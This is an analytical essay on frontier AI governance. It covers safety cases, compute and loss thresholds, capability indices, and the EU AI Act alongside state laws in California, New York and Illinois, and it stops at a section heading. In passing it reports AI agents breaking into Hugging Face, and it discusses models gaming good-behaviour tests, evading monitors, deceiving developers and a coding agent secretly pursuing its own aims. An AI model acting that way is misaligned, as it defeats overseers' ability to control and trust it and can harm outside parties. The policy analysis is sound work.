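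Critics then look for *defeaters*, the safety engineers' term for objections that would overturn a claim. One critic suspects that the model recognised the test and hid its ability. To check, the developer trains a copy of the model on some worked answers, which should bring out much of any hidden ability, and the score rises only to 18%. Another critic finds a commercial laboratory that will do the difficult steps for any paying customer. This objection is more serious, because a beginner who can pay someone else to do the laboratory work does not need the model's help with it. The low score is accurate, but it no longer supports the claim. The developer must show that the laboratory screens its customers, make a narrower claim, or add the safeguards.

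A bright-line threshold of 50% would have cleared this model without anyone asking about commercial laboratories. But the safety case improved only because a critic looked for flaws, and a case with lazy or friendly critics could have passed with the same flaw.

SecureBio thinks tests are useful for ruling out dangers. If a model does badly despite proper elicitation and clearly lacks the knowledge, people can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. That confidence depends on the quality of the elicitation, and the argument gets weaker as models improve. Once the troubleshooting score reaches 45%, the developer can hardly claim that the model is unable to help, and has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from getting that help.

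### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A careful safety case is of little use if the executive who approves it does not follow the argument. In the past, writing a good one was enough evidence that the people involved understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is no longer true, because companies make decisions in a hurry and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if no one has understood them.

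One proposal is for the decision-maker to write a short safety case whose main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. They must support that claim for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the company's framing of it. For each of these, they show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise it when something changes. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

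In the virus example, an executive who understands the case should be able to predict that a laboratory for hire would undermine it. The executive should also know which simplifications the case relies on, such as treating all beginners as alike, and be able to explain why they are accurate enough for this decision.

Barrett and colleagues work through two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, and must consider that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. Part of the company's case is that it could take the agent out of service. The researchers raise three timing problems with this: the delay between detecting trouble and responding, the chance that the agent becomes more capable in the meantime, and the code already in robots that customers have bought. The other scenario is the argument of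 Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the researchers chose because the uncertainty and the stakes are both much higher.

The method was workable in both scenarios, and applying it led the researchers to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them. The tests are a plausible way to examine an executive, but there is no evidence yet that executives who pass make better decisions.

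### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, and gave only Opus 4 its stronger AI Safety Level 3 protections. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said that the company had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4.

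That was enough under Anthropic's policy at the time, which required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet averaged 25% of the available marks, compared with 42% for those who also had Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who had Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 group scored about 1.7 times the internet-only average, and the Opus 4 group about 2.5 times. Opus 4 produced a smaller improvement in separate trials on laboratory protocols. Anthropic also asked experts to red-team the models and ran automated tests, including virology tasks and the design of DNA that evades commercial screening.

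The participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so in SecureBio's ranking the trial falls somewhere between a test of the model and a full trial with people. It could not show how many participants would have succeeded in making a weapon. But those who used the model scored more than twice as well as those who did not, which makes it hard for a company to sustain an argument from inability, the claim that its model is no significant help.

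Anthropic's response was limited. It ran classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal. The company reasoned that acting before it was certain would make the release simpler and let it improve the protections through experience. A false alarm would have meant some blocked questions and extra security work, while a miss could have led to a mass-casualty attack.

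A bright line at a twofold improvement on the acquisition trial would have separated the two models in the same way Anthropic's judgement did, but neither would have reached a line at threefold. Before the trial, it would have been hard to justify choosing two over three. Anthropic's approach did not depend on getting that number right, because its policy had already settled what to do in case of doubt, but it did depend on how much doubt the company would tolerate. Anthropic was satisfied that it could rule out the capability for Sonnet 4, even though that model also helped people write better plans, and a more cautious company might not have been.

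### The measures Kaplan proposes

On 30 November 2026, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity but had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, named several in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing OpenAI's loss figures and released Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it ignores later training, which Pachocki concedes.

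According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other measures alongside it, including a broad capability index measured after all training has finished. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, an unreleased model from November scores 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, a gap of 6.9 points, compared with 4.7 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Regulators could tell from the index that the company has a significantly stronger model internally, but not whether it is better at virology or at hacking. Companies also need common testing rules before they can use the index to compare themselves. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in the configurations available to the public.

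Kaplan also wants direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors. Such tests measure the model's ability and the safeguards together. A more capable model might be no harder to oversee than its predecessor if the monitor has improved at the same rate, but a general capability score could not show this.

The third measurement is how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people are still involved. Anthropic had already begun to publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the headline figure in September. That figure depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, so other companies would have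 to agree on a definition to produce a comparable one.

Outsiders cannot test models that a company has not released, so Kaplan's plan relies on independent evaluators who work inside the company. They would have access similar to employees' and would test the unreleased models most likely to speed up AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to hosting such evaluators. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) connects the plan to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait a fixed number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The evaluators could do their work in that time.

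Companies that measure several things could still use bright lines, by setting a limit on each measure and stopping when a model reached any of them. If they weigh the measures together instead, they will have to decide what to do about a model whose index score has jumped but which still cannot evade its monitors. One company might see a reason to stop and another a reason to continue, and a developer with a product to sell would be tempted to continue.

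### Judgements that suit the judge

The main objection to composite judgement is that a company assessing its own product can usually justify the conclusion it wanted, because it chooses which tests to run, which experts to ask and how much weight to give unfavourable results. This can happen without dishonesty if its staff examine the alarming evidence a little harder than the reassuring evidence. Anthropic erred on the side of caution with Opus 4, but a company that wanted to avoid the expense could have stressed that nobody in the trial had made anything.

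Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on "opaque judgment". Companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and they have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on tests of good behaviour because it behaves well, or because its training taught it to game those tests. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditors verifying companies' commitments is premature. Giving evaluators access does not solve everything either, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluator METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

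Supporters of composite judgement reply that a judgement can be open to scrutiny. A written safety case lets a critic identify the step that fails, as the critic in the virus example did. The company can also accept in advance that doubt counts in favour of safeguards, so that ambiguous evidence no longer helps it avoid them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further, proposing that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish their findings. A developer could still reason its way to a convenient answer, but it would have to defend that answer to evaluators who have access to the evidence and are not selling a product.

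Apollo accepts that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the developer pays little attention to them when it makes decisions. The developer must also make claims that somebody can test. Evaluators can test a claim that the developer's monitors will catch at least 95 of 100 attempts to steal files by staging those attempts. They cannot test a claim that a model is "acceptably safe" until the developer has broken it down into similarly testable claims.

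## The case for a line that triggers a fuller assessment

Breaking a safety claim into parts that outsiders can test takes skilled people and a lot of time. Nobody could do it for every AI model, and most models are too weak to be worth the effort. One solution is for regulators to use an easy-to-apply bright line to select which developers and models get a full assessment, then weigh the evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. Most frontier AI laws now in force start with such a line, but they differ a good deal in what follows.

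### Compute as a filter

In autumn 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published that autumn, answers that regulators should use both. Developers would test every model above a compute line for dangerous capabilities, and the regulator would restrict a model only if the test results justified it. The article calls it "foolish" to use compute alone to decide whether a company may deploy a model, because many large models may be harmless.

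The filter is meant to catch abilities that no current model has but the next generation might. Those abilities will probably appear first in models trained with more compute than any earlier model. In late 2024, a regulator could have set the line above the compute used for GPT-4 and below the amount people expected for GPT-5. If tests of the new generation found nothing dangerous, the regulator could have raised the line. Leading models tended to arrive in waves of similar ability, so one adjustment per wave might have been enough.

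Without a filter, every new model needs a full assessment. Suppose companies release 1,000 models a year and each assessment costs $300,000. Assessing them all costs $300 million, and start-ups pay much of that for models that could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon. If a compute line picks out 20 models, the total falls to $6 million, paid by companies that can afford huge training runs. Transformer considers the other filters worse. For instance, a regulator can count a model's users only after its release, which may be too late.

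A regulator can also afford to set this kind of line low, since a false alarm leads only to more testing.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

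A developer whose model crosses the line must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Article 52 lets the developer argue at the same time that the model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The compute line is therefore a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that follows from one fact unless the affected party proves otherwise.

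In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado reads the rebuttal as a chance for a company to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. On that reading, a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a disappointing model has a good argument. Excellent filters would not help a company whose model matches the leaders, because filters leave the model's underlying capabilities unchanged.

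The Commission can also include a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It judges the model on seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, results on benchmarks and other tests, reach among businesses, and number of registered end users. Most of the criteria have no fixed value, so this is a composite judgement. The exception is business reach, since a model is presumed to have a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

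Under Article 51, the Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve. It does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block but do not have to write.

A developer can still release a model that crosses the line, but has to evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

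### Tiers and margins in the Code of Practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk gives a developer very little guidance on how to do it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, describes a procedure. It focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

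For each risk, the developer sets *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer then writes *acceptance criteria*, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. When it applies them, it must leave a *safety margin* in case testers failed to elicit everything the model can do, the model improves after the assessment, or users get round its safeguards. The developer must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead.

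Suppose a developer sets a tier at 50% on a test of virology troubleshooting, and its new model scores 44%. Better elicitation has previously raised the developer's scores by up to eight points after release. With an eight-point margin, the developer must treat the model as scoring 52%, so it reaches the tier and needs the corresponding safeguards. A five-point margin would put it at 49%, below the tier. The Code lets the developer choose both the tier and the margin but requires it to justify them. Comparing the adjusted score with the tier takes no judgement, but choosing the tier and margin does, and those choices are at least written down before anyone sees the score.

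The Code also covers who in the company makes these decisions. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must describe the arrangement in their Safety and Security Frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that follows these rules properly will have someone check the work of the manager who owns a risk, though both still work for the company that wants to release the model.

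### California's SB 53

California replaced the vetoed bill with a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets the line at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the line.

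The second line is revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties, while smaller ones mainly have to publish basic information about their models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions follow, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and normally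 sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The state therefore decides which companies need thresholds but lets each company set its own. SB 53 does not require the state to approve them before a release. Supporters see this as a sensible way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a law under which officials trust companies to design their own precautions, because the companies have most of the expertise, but check their claims and collect evidence for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

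Under SB 53, unlike the EU Act, a developer cannot rebut the compute line and the state cannot designate a model below it. The law therefore covers a weak model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but not a highly capable one trained with 9 × 10^25. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though only the legislature can act on them. The department must consider whether companies can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check.

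### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a form very close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. The original had a $100 million minimum for computing costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. According to Maldonado, the amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording.

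The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 FLOP and $500 million lines but has slightly stronger requirements. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, and large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

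*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit. The Senate-passed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the two lines and starts the audits in 2028. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and they can see material it redacted from its public documents. They report on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law. The audits should expose a developer that ignores its own framework, but one that carefully follows a framework with thresholds in the wrong place could still pass.

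### What a legal definition can contain

All four laws start with compute, but a legislature has other options. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI written soon after the SB 1047 veto, compares five elements a legal definition could use.

| Element | Example | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | More than 10^26 FLOP | Easy to measure, and a developer can estimate them before training | A proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk |
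| Capabilities | High performance at tasks that threaten security | Stay relevant when training becomes more efficient | Hard to measure, and usually only after training |
| Risk | Making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons | Can leave out models that are capable but safe | Even harder to measure than capability |
| Novelty | Any model whose abilities regulators do not yet understand | Covers unforeseen dangers, and models drop out as they become familiar | Someone must decide which models are familiar |
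| Deployment | Number of users | Indicates how widely harm could spread | Too little information to use alone |

American chemical law already uses novelty as a trigger. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list is "new" and needs permission. An AI regulator would find it harder to decide what counts as new, because a developer can change a model every week, while a chemical stays the same substance from one sample to the next.

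A definition's effect also depends on whether it joins its criteria with "or" or "and". A version of SB 1047 from May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* with enough compute to be expected to perform similarly to a 2024 model trained with that much. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *and* at a cost of more than $100 million. The May version would cover a 2030 model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and outperformed everything from 2024, but the final version would not. The final version would also leave out a model that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but cost only $40 million because computing had become cheaper. Legislators should prefer "or" if they fear missing a dangerous model more than burdening small companies, and "and" if the reverse is true.

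No definition will last long without changes. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers based on their theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so the government had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

An agency can usually update a definition faster than a legislature can, but a US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and answer public comments, which takes several months to several years. A court may also reject the new definition. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2011, for instance, a court let the Department of Energy count motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors", although manufacturers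 objected that anything above one horsepower was too powerful. A court today would choose the reading it found more convincing. The Institute for Law and AI therefore advises Congress to give an agency explicit power to define the term. Even then, a power to change the number of FLOP might not let the agency switch to a better measure.

### Models that never reach the second stage

The most obvious weakness of a filter is that nobody has to examine the models it lets through. Suppose a quiz and a red team each miss one dangerous model in five, for unrelated reasons. If either can flag a model on its own, together they miss only one in 25. If the red team sees only the models that the quiz has flagged, they miss nine in 25, because both have to catch the model. When the first line misses many dangerous models, a more careful second stage cannot make up for it, because those models never reach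 that stage.

The developers of small but capable models are the main concern. Maldonado points out that a company can distil or prune a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Reasoning models add to the problem because they do much of their computing when answering questions rather than in training. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

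Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and for answering questions, or adding a clause for models with similar capabilities to those above the line, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". The clause is a little circular, since a regulator must know something about a model's capabilities to decide whether anyone should test them. Cheap public benchmarks might be good enough for that. The EU's power to designate models deals with the same problem, but only if the Commission or its scientists notice the right model in time.

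Lowering the line would catch more of these models but would also bring in more harmless ones, and their number is growing anyway. No model on the market had passed 10^26 FLOP when a presidential order first used the figure in 2023. Maldonado cites projections from Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If nobody raises the line, it will select hundreds of models instead of the intended handful, and the saving that justified it will shrink. Raising it would leave out more of the efficient models that worry Maldonado. She proposes that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the danger better, but companies would find it harder to tell in advance whether the law covered them.

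### A second stage run by the developer

A model that crosses the line gets a fuller assessment, but that assessment is still a composite judgement that a company makes about its own product. It has all the weaknesses of such judgements, and they would remain even if the line picked out exactly the models that need assessment.

This matters most where the second stage is weak. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One possible gap is in the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens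 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a hacking test that got out of hand qualifies. The compute line would have selected the right sort of company, but the state might still have had no right to a report.

The two-stage approach is still better than using a compute line alone, because at least someone assesses the model. Its value depends on whether an outsider can then overrule the developer. The Commission has some power to do so. An Illinois auditor can only report, although a bad report may lead the attorney general to act.

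### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, accept that the law needs a simple first line but would apply it to companies rather than models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

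They argue partly that training compute is becoming a poor guide and is hard to define. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding in 2024, and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's line. A legislature also has to decide whether to count compute used to generate synthetic training data or used in failed runs. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. Different states could answer these questions differently, so a model could cross the line in one state but not in another. A company's annual spending changes more slowly and is easier for legislators to understand.

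Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from the company. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might own one model that acts autonomously but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker one that has some, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Rules about individual models would miss these risks. They compare AI developers to banks, where one bad process can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for drug law to begin with the product.

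A law that covers the company rather than individual models does not need to define a "new" model. It can require the company to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities it has found in anything it is building, and to report major decisions in between. It also does not give the company a reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, as a law that applied only to models with such capabilities would.

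One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that there are so few frontier firms that evasion would be obvious. They have more trouble with dangerous models from companies below the spending line. If such models became common, they think entity-based rules would still be necessary for the leading firms but might not be enough, and they admit they do not have "any very good answer" for the rest. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

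A defender of compute lines can add that spending is a proxy too, since a company can spend $1 billion on research without producing a dangerous model. Transformer had already argued that a model's performance is less closely related to the money spent on it than to its training compute. A spending line also doesn't change the second stage. Once the law covers a company, somebody still has to decide which of its models need stronger safeguards, using a test score, a weighing of evidence or both.

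SB 53, which California enacted less than three months after the proposal, falls between the two positions. A single model above 10^26 FLOP brings a company under the law, but the main duties depend on the company's revenue and extend to its internal practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixed approach as a sensible intermediate step. But tests based on revenue and research spending can classify the same company differently. A start-up that raises $3 billion from investors, spends it on research and sells almost nothing would pass the $1 billion spending test but would not be a "large" developer in California.

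A newer California bill, SB 27, uses the spending test directly. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Legislators introduced it on 7 December 2026, and it is not law. It would limit the share of computing power these companies could devote to frontier research and delay their use of new models to automate that research. Those restrictions would apply without anyone first finding a particular model dangerous, so a mistake in drawing the line would harm a company much more than an unnecessary assessment would.

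## Does any single number track dangerous capability?

SB 27 sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Both thresholds depend on the assumption that a model's training compute is a fair guide to what it can do. Limits on pretraining loss and test scores depend on similar assumptions. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough about their models to check some of these assumptions.

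To work as a bright line, a number has to rank models roughly by danger, so that models above the line are mostly more dangerous than those below it. The ranking also has to stay roughly accurate when developers change how they build models, or the regulator will have to keep moving the line.

### Compute and the dispute over 10^25

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate how much compute the company needs. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that the figure includes later training as well as pretraining.

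"Most" allows for exceptions, and in the same thread Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The disclosure therefore shows that models near the frontier were below that threshold, but doesn't prove that the year's strongest model was.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says McCandlish concluded from this that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss highly capable models. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

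A company that asks for a rule covering more of its own models is probably sincere about the danger, but it may also be better able to afford the rule than its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made this complaint. In October, Anthropic proposed the 10^25 FLOP threshold in a draft federal bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks wrote it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that the costs would fall hardest on small firms and independent developers.

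McCandlish's disclosure four days later undermines the comparison with leading models. If models near the frontier take less than 10^26 FLOP, that is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

The argument about costs is stronger. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more companies will be able to as chips improve. Whether this matters depends on what the law requires. A $300,000 assessment would add about 2% to the cost of that run, while the security and audits expected of a large laboratory could add far more. Legislators can also spare small firms by combining the compute threshold with a test of revenue or spending, as SB 53 and SB 27 do.

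### How better algorithms loosen the link

A model's ability depends on how much compute the developer uses and on how well it uses it. Researchers often combine the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. A legal threshold based only on training compute doesn't adjust for this, so each improvement in method raises the effective compute of new models trained just below the threshold.

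Nesov's guesses about Anthropic suggest how quickly this could happen. He considers the possibility that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and thinks methods that became available afterwards, in 2026, cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. If he is right on both counts, a company with those methods could match Fable 5 using 10^26 FLOP. Two more improvements of that size would bring the figure down to 1.1 × 10^25, barely above Anthropic's proposed line. Nesov is an outsider and his guesses may be well off, but errors in them would mainly change how long the line lasts.

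Kaplan, who works at the company, makes the same point. According to 机器之心, he says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in ability over the past few years, and that loss now reflects a model's ability much better than total training compute does. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

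He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need vast amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A company's total compute may therefore be a better indicator of its capacity to produce the next dangerous model than the size of any one run, which favours rules that apply to developers.

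A fall in the compute needed for dangerous models could weaken international agreements more than domestic laws. backslashN worries about agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish algorithmic advances because anyone using them would need a cluster large enough to be monitored. If a dangerous model needs less compute each year, smaller, unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough. Nesov replies that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities turn out to need.

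A compute threshold can still separate frontier laboratories from the thousands of companies that train small models. It is much less useful for ranking frontier models by capability, because an inefficient developer can use as much compute as an efficient one and end up with a weaker model.

### Same loss, different abilities

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that most planned AI laws assumed developers would make models more capable by pretraining ever larger ones. Companies were already turning to models that reason at length before answering. This shift makes compute harder to count, but it is a bigger problem for pretraining loss, the measure Pachocki wants developers to use in setting common limits.

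Loss has an advantage over compute because a more efficient pretraining method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. But Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and found large differences in ability between models with almost the same loss. The figures below appear in 机器之心's report, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, gives them slightly rounded.

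| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. o3 also scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss is only 0.002 lower. The best score on the original Epoch index has risen by about 16.6 points a year, so if the two scales are similar, 22 points is about sixteen months of progress.

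The cause is reinforcement learning, which developers carry out after pretraining. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model gradually gets better at working through a problem in steps, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 heavily in this way.

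Developers calculate the reported loss before reinforcement learning, so it reflects none of this. Recalculating it afterwards would not solve the problem, because this training rewards correct answers rather than accurate predictions of other people's text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's index score from its loss and release date. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. For a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). At that rate, two models with the same loss released two years apart would differ by about 14 points, almost as much as GPT-4o and o1 do. To hold ability constant, a regulator would have to keep tightening the limit on loss.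 Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on loss left later training as the main way to improve them.

The two measures have also moved at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, but Cotra and Denain's analysis of the fall shows no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心. A regulator who watched only loss would have seen little change in 2024 and 2025, then a dramatic change in 2026.

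### Comparing one company's loss with another's

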